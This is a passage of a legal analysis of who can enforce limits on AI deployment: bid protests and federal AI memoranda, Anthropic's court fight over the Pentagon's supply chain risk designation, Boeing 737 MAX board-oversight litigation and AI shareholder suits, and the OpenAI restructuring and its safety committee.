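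The history favors the majority, since an older statute on buying computers had combined almost the same broad language about legal violations with the narrow definition of who could complain. But the ruling leaves hardly anyone to enforce the duties that apply after an award. The majority suggested that main contractors could protest, or that several small suppliers could bid together. CACI, however, had no reason to protest against its own project, and a small supplier would need to find partners for a joint bid before knowing whether the agency will break the law. The majority left open whether a company like Percipient could sue in an ordinary federal court.

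Bidders can enforce the rule if the agency breaks it early enough. In 2018 the software company Palantir won an appeal after the Army ignored its commercial product in a solicitation. The Army then tested the product and bought it. Clement, Hume and Kaplan argue that agencies can now avoid such cases by waiting until after the award to decide whether to buy software or develop it.

The practical argument for the majority's position is that allowing such suits would cause delay. According to Blank Rome's *Federal Circuit Clarifies “Interested Party” Status in Percipient.ai v. United States*, a law firm's commentary, the dissenting judge in 2024 feared that thousands of subcontractors would bring claims and slow major programs. That concern is serious for a contract with dozens of suppliers, though a court could partly address it by dismissing weak claims quickly. Percipient asked the Supreme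 Court to review the decision, and the Court declined on January 12, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*. No court ruled on whether the agency had broken the law.

### What a losing bidder can do

A company that did bid has much more power. It can file a bid protest, a formal objection to how the government ran the tender or chose the winner, with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress. The protest often stops the purchase automatically. If the GAO notifies the agency of a protest before the award, the agency generally can't award the contract. If the notice comes within ten days after the award, or within five days after a required meeting where the agency explains its choice to the losing bidder, the agency must tell the winner to stop work. The GAO has 100 days after the filing to decide, and it met that deadline in every case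 in fiscal year 2025, according to its annual report to Congress (GAO, 2025).

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security awards a $40 million contract on March 1 for software that flags suspicious travelers in airport camera footage. The runner-up protests on March 9. The GAO tells the department within a day, and work stops. The GAO has until June 17 to decide, so the protest can delay the project by more than three months even if it fails.

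Travelers whom the software will watch can't protest, because they did not bid. Neither can privacy groups or the officers who will have to act on the alerts. The runner-up can protest without claiming that the software is dangerous. It will usually argue that the department scored the bids wrongly, and it may want to sell a system that watches travelers just as closely. Accuracy or bias comes into the dispute only if the department made it a criterion for choosing the winner.

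The department can override the stay after an award if it finds in writing that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States, or that urgent and compelling circumstances won't allow it to wait. The protester can challenge the override in the Court of Federal Claims. The right to protest also has a large exception for orders under existing contracts, which is how agencies buy much of their software. A company can protest a defense order only if the order exceeds $35 million, a threshold Congress raised from $25 million after Percipient sued. An agency could therefore add a $20 million AI tool to an existing contract without much risk of a protest.

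Protests rarely end in a formal win. In fiscal year 2025, companies filed 1,688 protests, and the GAO decided 380 on the merits and upheld 53, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). But protesters got some relief in 52 percent of cases, mostly because agencies corrected their mistakes before a ruling. The GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply, and the GAO must report any that don't to Congress.

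The defense authorization act for 2026 makes delay more expensive for companies that protest and lose, through a "loser pays" provision with financial penalties in certain circumstances. *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (Washington Technology, 2025), an article by three government contracts lawyers, describes the provision and finds no wave of frivolous protests in the data.

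### Federal rules that outsiders can't enforce

Federal policy does consider the people an AI system affects. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda to agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Software that picks out travelers for questioning would probably qualify.

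Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects in writing. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who run it, make sure a person can intervene, and give affected people a way to appeal. It must also seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they were supposed to stop using systems that fell short. The purchasing memorandum tells agencies to write contracts that let them meet these requirements. It also tells them to avoid dependence on one supplier and to keep suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent.

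These practices come close to what Edward Bridges won from South Wales Police in court, but the exceptions are broad. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and small pilot programs can be exempt. The first memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, so it almost certainly doesn't cover SAFFIRE.

Nobody outside government can enforce the memoranda directly. They are instructions from the president's staff to agencies, and the executive order behind them disclaims any right that a person could enforce in court. A traveler might sue over a particular decision and cite the agency's failure to test the software as evidence that the agency acted arbitrarily, but she could not sue over the missing test alone. New York's call takers, by contrast, can rely on a statute. A president can also replace the memoranda at any time,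 as President Trump's budget office did with the Biden administration's versions.

A competitor may be able to enforce some of these rules indirectly. The GAO does not normally uphold a protest just because an agency ignored internal policy. But if the department writes a bias test into the solicitation and then picks a supplier that skipped it, the runner-up can protest. The traveler would then benefit from the test, but only a rival supplier could insist on it, and it would do so only while that served its commercial interest.

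### A supplier that set limits on use

Suppliers can also restrict what a customer does with AI through their terms of sale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In a memo dated January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

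Talks broke down at the end of February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. In letters dated March 3, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might sabotage their products or use them to spy. The department had never before applied the label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

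A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere, and the department could have done only that. Instead, the designation also restricted what other contractors could use in their work for the military. Anthropic clearly had standing, since the decision named it and it lost business as a result. It sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had invoked two statutes whose challenges go to different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief.

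| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | March 26: preliminary injunction against the designation | April 8: no pause while the case continued |
| Main ruling | August: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | The government appealed the March injunction | On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

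The law firm A&O Shearman warned contractors that the March injunction did not remove their obligations under the second statute. Anthropic therefore had to win both cases to clear its name with military buyers.

The California case went to Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the applicants' lawsuit against Workday. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation, she wrote (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Her strongest evidence was that the department had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if officials feared sabotage.

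The Washington judges gave the department more latitude from the start. In April they accepted that Anthropic's financial losses were irreparable because it could not recover them from the government. The Meta employees could not show this about their lost pay. But the judges refused to pause the designation, since a pause would make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The majority found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

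The wording of the two statutes partly explains the different results. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. But the Washington majority also found no constitutional violation, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding of retaliation.

At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because its competitors' models are unpredictable too. The department's dependence on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude is a better argument. A commander could reasonably worry about relying on a supplier that objects to some missions and can change the software. Many people would also say that elected officials, not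 a company, should decide what the military may lawfully do. But those are reasons to buy from another supplier, and they don't show that Anthropic might sabotage anything.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision by November 20. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

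Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes any US company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other suppliers agree, fewer of them will limit how their products are used. Americans who don't want the military to analyze their data in bulk had no part in either lawsuit. They could not have enforced Anthropic's terms, and the company could have dropped them without asking anyone. Its shareholders could not have enforced the terms either, but shareholders can sometimes sue directors who ignore a product's dangers.

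## Shareholders: the Boeing 737 MAX lawsuit

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in the Java Sea in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software known as MCAS had pushed the plane's nose down. Public pension funds that held Boeing shares sued the company's directors, and in September 2021 a Delaware judge allowed their main claim to proceed. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, but the lawsuit is the leading case on how directors must oversee a safety-critical automated system.

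### What MCAS did and what the directors heard

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) recounts the history as the shareholders alleged it, because a judge must accept specific allegations as true at that stage. Boeing was losing ground to a fuel-efficient Airbus, so it put larger engines on an existing model instead of designing a new plane. The position of the engines tended to make the nose rise in flight, and MCAS corrected this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down.

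Boeing first designed MCAS to act only when both the plane's angle to the oncoming air and its G-force were high. In 2016 it changed the software to act on a high angle alone, which MCAS read from a single sensor. Bad weather or a bird could make the sensor fail, and the software would then push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. Boeing's internal analysis found that this could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed that pilots would take four. The pilots of the first plane searched their emergency checklist, which did not mention MCAS.

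Little of this reached the board. It had no committee for airplane safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. When it approved the 737 MAX in 2011, no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. A week after the first crash, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg emailed the directors that the fleet was safe. By then the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was concluding that, without a fix, the fleet would have a fatal crash every two or three years. The board held its first call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

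### Whose claim it was

Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit. They owe neither duty to passengers or patients, but directors of a public benefit corporation, a form some AI developers use, must also weigh a stated public purpose. Zurn called the dead and their families the primary victims. She acknowledged that it might seem callous to turn to shareholders' losses, but wrote that "corporate law recognizes another set of victims".

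The business judgment rule protects directors from most complaints. Courts presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the company's interest, and won't consider whether a decision was wise unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption. One justification is that shareholders want directors to take some risks. Delaware, where about two-thirds of the largest US companies are incorporated, also lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, including gross negligence. Where a charter does this, shareholders suing directors for damages have to show disloyalty or bad faith.

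The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, so the right to sue over the directors' failures belonged to Boeing. The board normally decides whether a company sues, and here it would have had to sue its own members. A derivative suit lets a shareholder bring the claim on the company's behalf, with any money going to the company. The shareholder must have owned shares when the wrong occurred. The neighbor who objects to the hospital's triage tool could therefore buy one share and gain standing to sue over the directors' later failures, but not over an accident that had already happened.

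Before suing, the shareholder must ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile, usually because too many directors face liability themselves. Boeing had twelve directors when the first suit was filed, and the funds argued that nine of them faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The funds had to support this with specific facts.

### From Caremark to Marchand

Directors' duty to monitor their company comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after its employees gave doctors illegal payments for referrals. Chancellor William Allen reasoned that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He called a claim for breaching this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

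Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later. A shareholder has to show that the directors either made no attempt to set up a reporting system or had one and consciously ignored its reports. In both cases, the shareholder must also show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty.

Few of these claims survived a motion to dismiss before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). That case concerned Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream, after listeria in its products killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court considered food safety "mission critical" for such a company, yet the board had no committee for it, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court held that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food regulations did not amount to oversight by the board.

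Zurn found the allegations against Boeing "remarkably similar". She also held that the directors had plausibly ignored a red flag, the first crash. The hardest thing to show was that the directors knew they were falling short, and their own emails helped the funds show it. Days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins had proposed spending a whole board meeting on quality, which Zurn took as evidence that the directors knew what the board should have been doing.

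### What the settlement bought

The parties settled for $237.5 million within about two months of the ruling. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) records that this was the largest recovery in a Delaware oversight case. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, and no director contributed personally or admitted fault. Boeing had estimated its costs from the crashes at more than $22 billion, so it recovered about 1 percent of them.

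The New York state pension fund, the larger of the two lead plaintiffs, held about 0.2 percent of Boeing's stock, so its indirect share of the settlement was worth about $480,000. The victims' families received nothing from this case. They had other sources of compensation, such as Boeing's 2025 agreement with the Justice Department to pay them another $444.5 million.

The funds also won changes that a judge could not have ordered after a trial. Boeing agreed to have at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, separate the roles of chair and chief executive, require regular safety reports to the board, and run an ombudsperson program for five years. These terms made directors more likely to hear about a dangerous design, but gave shareholders no say over any particular plane.

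At the hearing, the funds' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, conceded that it would have been very hard to prove that better oversight before the first crash would have kept the flawed plane off the market. The funds' argument that the directors should have acted between the two crashes was stronger. So even in the leading oversight case, the claim was weakest on the original decision to deploy the software.

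### Legal risk and business risk

Courts treat a board's failure to monitor compliance with the law differently from its failure to foresee a business loss, because directors may choose how much business risk to accept but have no discretion to break the law. In 2009, shareholders argued that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about the subprime mortgage market, where the bank lost billions of dollars. The Court of Chancery dismissed that claim, reasoning that companies make money by taking risks and that a judge who already knows a bet has failed can't fairly assess whether it was sensible.

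A second Boeing case shows how much this distinction can exclude. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). She treated an inexperienced workforce and defective supplier parts largely as business risks, and found that other alleged warnings had nothing to do with the door plug.

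One warning did concern a legal requirement. Workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and a 2023 report to the board said that efforts to fix this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn held that this was not a red flag requiring the board to act, because management was paying close attention to the problem. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) notes that the directors' duty was not in question just because a risk had materialized.

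Zurn worried that the shareholders' approach would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. That is a good reason for the ruling, since boards would otherwise have an incentive to ask for fewer reports. But together the two Boeing decisions mean directors are fairly safe once they receive regular reports and see managers working on a problem, even if the problem persists. Ervine (2026) adds in *Duty of Oversight* that good board records may persuade shareholders' lawyers not to sue.

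*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) found that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Under the reasoning of earlier cases, the outcome of such a claim depends mostly on whether a law covers the risk. A hiring tool that may discriminate presents a legal risk, and so does a model whose developer must follow a published safety plan. A chatbot that annoys customers, or an expensive system that does not work, presents a business risk.

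The triage tool falls in between. Patient safety is regulated and central to a hospital company, so directors could be liable if they never received reports about it. They would almost certainly not be liable if they received quarterly reports and still chose a mediocre tool.

The outcome is less clear when an AI product could kill people but no safety law covers it. *Marchand* and the first Boeing case both involved regulated products. A shareholder could argue that the safety of a company's main product is mission critical even without a regulator, which seems right, but a court could instead treat the danger as an ordinary business risk. Shareholders would then have the least power over unregulated AI products.

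### Lawsuits over AI

The AI suits that shareholders filed against directors in 2026 mostly stay on the legal side of the line by alleging that the company broke the law. Four concern the data that companies used to train AI:

| Company | Filed | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | April 2026 | Directors adopted an unlawful strategy of using copyrighted material |
| Microsoft | June 2026 | Directors allowed copyright infringement and misled shareholders about the AI strategy |
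| Apple | August 2026 | Directors knowingly used copyrighted material |
| Alphabet | November 2026 | Directors allowed training on pirated works and on people's voiceprints |

A union pension plan brought the Adobe case, according to AI Law Wiki. The shareholder in the Microsoft case sued 14 directors and officers, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' and officers' insurance. The Apple complaint alleges that the defendants knew their strategy could lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) lists 13 defendants in the Alphabet case, the newest of these, including the company's founders. These accounts describe the complaints, and none reports a ruling.

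The D&O Diary describes the Microsoft case as a "follow on" to lawsuits by copyright holders. The shareholder's claim depends on the copyright holders' claims, because the company has lost little if it did not infringe. None of the four suits is mainly about whether an AI product is dangerous to use. Someone injured by an AI product would probably have to sue the company first, and shareholders could then claim that the directors had allowed the injury.

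Another group of cases ended without a decision on the merits. In 2024 Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware, alleging among other things that Elon Musk had diverted opportunities from Tesla to xAI, the AI company he founded, and that the board had failed to oversee him. Shareholders then approved Tesla's move to Texas and a bylaw requiring such suits to be filed there. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026) reports that a judge enforced the bylaw in April 2026 and dismissed the cases.

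Shareholders can also sue for their own losses if a company misled them, but that claim concerns what the company said about a product. They have no such claim if the company described the product's risks honestly. In December 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim of this kind over Tesla's marketing of its driver-assistance technology, partly because Tesla had stated that its cars needed a fully attentive driver, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025).

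### Less access to company records

Before presenting their full case, Boeing's shareholders requested company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders inspect such records for a proper purpose. The records showed them what the directors had written. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) treats the settlement as proof of how much such requests matter. They matter because shareholders normally can't demand documents in the lawsuit itself until a judge has ruled on whether it may proceed. According to an article on Mondaq, Zurn applied that rule in the second Boeing case in June 2025, even to documents the two sides had already exchanged in a related federal case.

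In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. They can now generally see only certain formal records listed in the law, such as board minutes, materials given to the board for its decisions, and annual financial statements. To get anything else, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is essential. The list does not include emails between directors, like the one from Collins.

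The funds could probably still have brought their case under the new rules, because minutes that never mention safety would show that the board had not discussed it. But the funds would have had trouble proving what the directors knew after the first crash, which was the stronger part of their claim. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must also have some credible basis for suspecting it, so worry about an AI tool that has not yet caused harm would usually not be enough.

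The same amendments protect deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, if independent directors or the other shareholders properly approve them. This protection could block some claims like those over xAI, but it does not change the duty to monitor.

Texas goes further and lets companies require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of the stock before bringing a derivative suit. Tesla has adopted that threshold. Boeing had about 587 million shares in 2022, so 3 percent would have been 17.6 million. The two pension funds that led the Boeing suit together held about 1.2 million.

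### Shareholder proposals

A shareholder can object before anything goes wrong by putting a proposal to a vote. Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to print an eligible shareholder's proposal in the material it sends out before its annual meeting. Someone who has held $2,000 of stock for three years qualifies. State law leaves the running of the company to the directors, so nearly all of these proposals are requests, which the board can ignore even if a majority votes for them.

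The company may leave out a shareholder proposal about its "ordinary business operations". This exclusion covers day-to-day matters and proposals that try to micromanage the company, but not proposals that raise a significant policy issue. A proposal telling the hospital company to drop its triage tool would probably fail, because choosing equipment is a day-to-day management decision. A request for a yearly report on how the board oversees AI in patient care would have a better chance.

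Shareholder proposals about AI have followed that pattern. In January 2024 the SEC's staff refused to let Apple exclude a proposal from the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, asking for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal won 37.5 percent of the vote the next month. A similar proposal at Netflix won about 43 percent in June 2024, and one at Microsoft on misinformation from AI won about 21 percent in December 2023. These votes are high for proposals that management opposed, and companies sometimes negotiate after such a vote. But all three proposals asked for information, not for a company to stop or change a deployment. At Alphabet and Meta the founders control most of the votes, so no proposal can win a majority without their support.

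The SEC has since become less helpful to shareholders. In February 2025 its staff said it would consider whether an issue was significant to the particular company, not just to society. In November 2025 it announced that it would stop ruling on most disputes over whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals for the season running to September 30, 2026. Companies only had to notify the SEC that they were leaving a proposal out, and shareholders who disagreed had to go to court. SEC chair Paul Atkins has also suggested that Delaware law may not allow shareholders to make nonbinding proposals at all.

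### Can shareholders hold back a risky deployment?

A shareholder can in theory ask for an injunction against a deployment, but would have to overcome the business judgment rule, and a court would be very unlikely to grant one unless the directors were knowingly breaking the law. Otherwise, shareholders usually sue after the company has lost money, and these suits can be slow. After the door plug accident, the FAA grounded 171 planes within hours and capped production that month, but the shareholders' case lasted until August 2026, when it was dismissed.

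Fear of being sued may still make directors more careful in advance, and Boeing's conduct after the first settlement offers some support for this. Its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the company postponed some production targets. But regulators and prosecutors had also demanded reforms, so the shareholder lawsuit wasn't the only pressure on Boeing. Directors also rarely pay anything themselves. The D&O Diary notes that some insurers have developed exclusions for AI claims. These could make directors more cautious, but competition among insurers makes the exclusions hard to impose for now.

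Shareholders may not want to stop a dangerous product. Suppose an AI system has a 90 percent chance of earning a company $10 billion and a 10 percent chance of an accident that costs the company $20 billion and other people $100 billion. On average the company gains $7 billion, so its shareholders should favor the launch. Counting the harm to other people, the launch loses $3 billion on average. Making the company pay for all the harm would weaken shareholders' reason to favor the launch, but they can lose only the value of their shares. If the company were worth $50 billion, they would still gain $4 billion on average.

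Large pension funds have broader interests, because they own shares in most big companies and would suffer if one of them damaged the whole economy, and because their members fly on planes. But each board owes its duty to its own company, so a fund can't sue Boeing's directors over losses at an airline. When shareholders do restrain a deployment, it is because the danger to other people also threatens the company's value. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so state attorneys general oversee its directors instead, and some used that power when OpenAI restructured.

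## Attorneys general and a nonprofit board: the OpenAI restructuring

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. When it sought a more conventional corporate form for its business, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued to stop it. In October 2025 they allowed the change on conditions, including that OpenAI keep a committee that can halt the release of an AI model.

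### Who may enforce a charity's mission

The people a charity exists to help usually can't sue when its directors neglect its purpose, because so many people could sue that the charity would spend its money on lawyers. US states therefore leave enforcement mainly to the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". She is elected by the voters of Delaware, which has about a million residents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had a say, because he supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

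A few people besides the attorney general can sue. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state's Supreme Court changed that when it let a minority of a medical college's trustees sue the majority. It reasoned that relying on the attorney general alone was impractical and that trustees are too few to swamp a charity with lawsuits.

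California's Corporations Code now lists who may sue over a charity's assets, including the charity itself, its officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone with the attorney general's permission, known as a relator. A ChatGPT user who thinks the next model is dangerous would need that permission, and the attorney general can refuse it.

### A charity with a company beneath it

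In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could offer investors capped profits, and moved nearly all its staff and technology there. The nonprofit's board kept control. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, and the nonprofit would run projects in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that it was complying with the law and that many of the arguments in a petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

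Jennings had opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. In May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. That September the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. MLex (2025) reported that they said safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. No court has tested that position, but if it is right, an attorney general can treat deploying an unsafe chatbot as a breach of charity law without waiting for an injured person to sue.

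OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Jennings issued a "statement of no objection", and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Much of their leverage came from their power to delay the plan. Part of a $40 billion funding round depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025, so a lawsuit could have cost OpenAI billions even if it had won.

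### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's conditions are very similar. Both cover the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

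If those thresholds permitted any model that scored below 50 on a test of hacking ability, and a new model scored 45, the committee could still hold it back until engineers fixed a weakness that the test missed. The California agreement also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On such matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

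The exact extent of the committee's authority is unclear. The agreement refers to a September 2024 board resolution that was still not public when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign led by former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and lawyers from advocacy groups.

Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, chairs the committee. The chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. According to The Decoder, the other members in 2024 were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. In September 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Christiano led OpenAI's research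 on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government's AI testing center.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee is concerned with more than catastrophes, and that its remit could include a chatbot whose poor design harms users' mental health (Fortune, 2025).

Kolter testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee has used its power to delay releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Nothing public shows that it has permanently stopped a model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some work on its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns, but management may have made that decision without the committee.

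### What the attorneys general can see and do

The California agreement gives Bonta's office regular access to OpenAI, but most of its specific rights concern corporate structure:

| Subject | What the attorney general gets |
|---|---|
| Operations and progress toward the mission | Meetings with senior company staff every quarter and with Foundation directors twice a year, plus a yearly public report |
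| A sale of control, a new mission, weaker Foundation rights over the company, or a move out of California | 21 days' written notice, and experts at the Foundation's expense |
| The committee's authority | Advance notice of material changes, and a copy of the contract that sets out its right of approval |
| The release of a particular model | Nothing specific |

Disputes over the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it alone. If OpenAI cut the committee's powers without telling Bonta, he could ask a judge to enforce the agreement. A user or an OpenAI employee could not, because the agreement applies only to the two parties.

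An attorney general who considered a release dangerous would have a harder case. The agreement lets the committee halt a release but does not specify when it must. The attorney general would have to argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission, for instance by knowingly approving an unsafe model because the company needed the revenue. Courts usually presume that directors acted properly, and the committee would hold most of the evidence. Not For Private Gain therefore proposes that the attorneys general require a written record of each important safety decision when the committee makes it. California's attorney general can demand documents from a charity but has to know which ones to request.

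### Musk's lawsuit as a donor

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission himself. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He had left the board in 2018, so he could not sue as a director. In August 2024 he sued as a donor in federal court in California, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use money for the specific purpose it was given for. An unconditional gift to a charity's general funds creates no such trust, but Musk said he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

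In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. She considered it a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, so Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

OpenAI also argued that a donor has no standing to enforce a charitable trust. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, supported that position, but under the 2012 edition the person who created the trust can sue. In her January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers found that California courts follow the newer edition and held that Musk had standing.

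She rejected a second objection, that Musk had given up any legal interest by donating through intermediaries. Much of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity. The firms legally own the money and take the donor's advice on where to send it. The judge noted that the funds had followed Musk's advice, and that accepting OpenAI's argument would weaken enforcement for a large share of charitable trusts.

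The order left for trial whether a trust existed, and the evidence was mixed. In September 2017 Musk had emailed his cofounders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". But Musk himself had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla.

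The three-week trial was decided on whether Musk had sued in time. A three-year limit applied, so he had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the alleged breach before August 2021. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk had written publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk argued that he learned the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. Michigan Public (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026, an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed and dismissed the case.

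The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). It also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. By the time he sued, Musk owned xAI, an OpenAI competitor. This did not affect his standing, but it is a reason not to rely on donors to represent the public.

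The ruling on standing helps only donors who attach specific conditions to their gifts. Someone who donated money for safety testing might be able to sue if OpenAI spent it on advertising, but not because a new model was unsafe. Attorneys general also have more time to sue, since California law gives them ten years to bring most such cases.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

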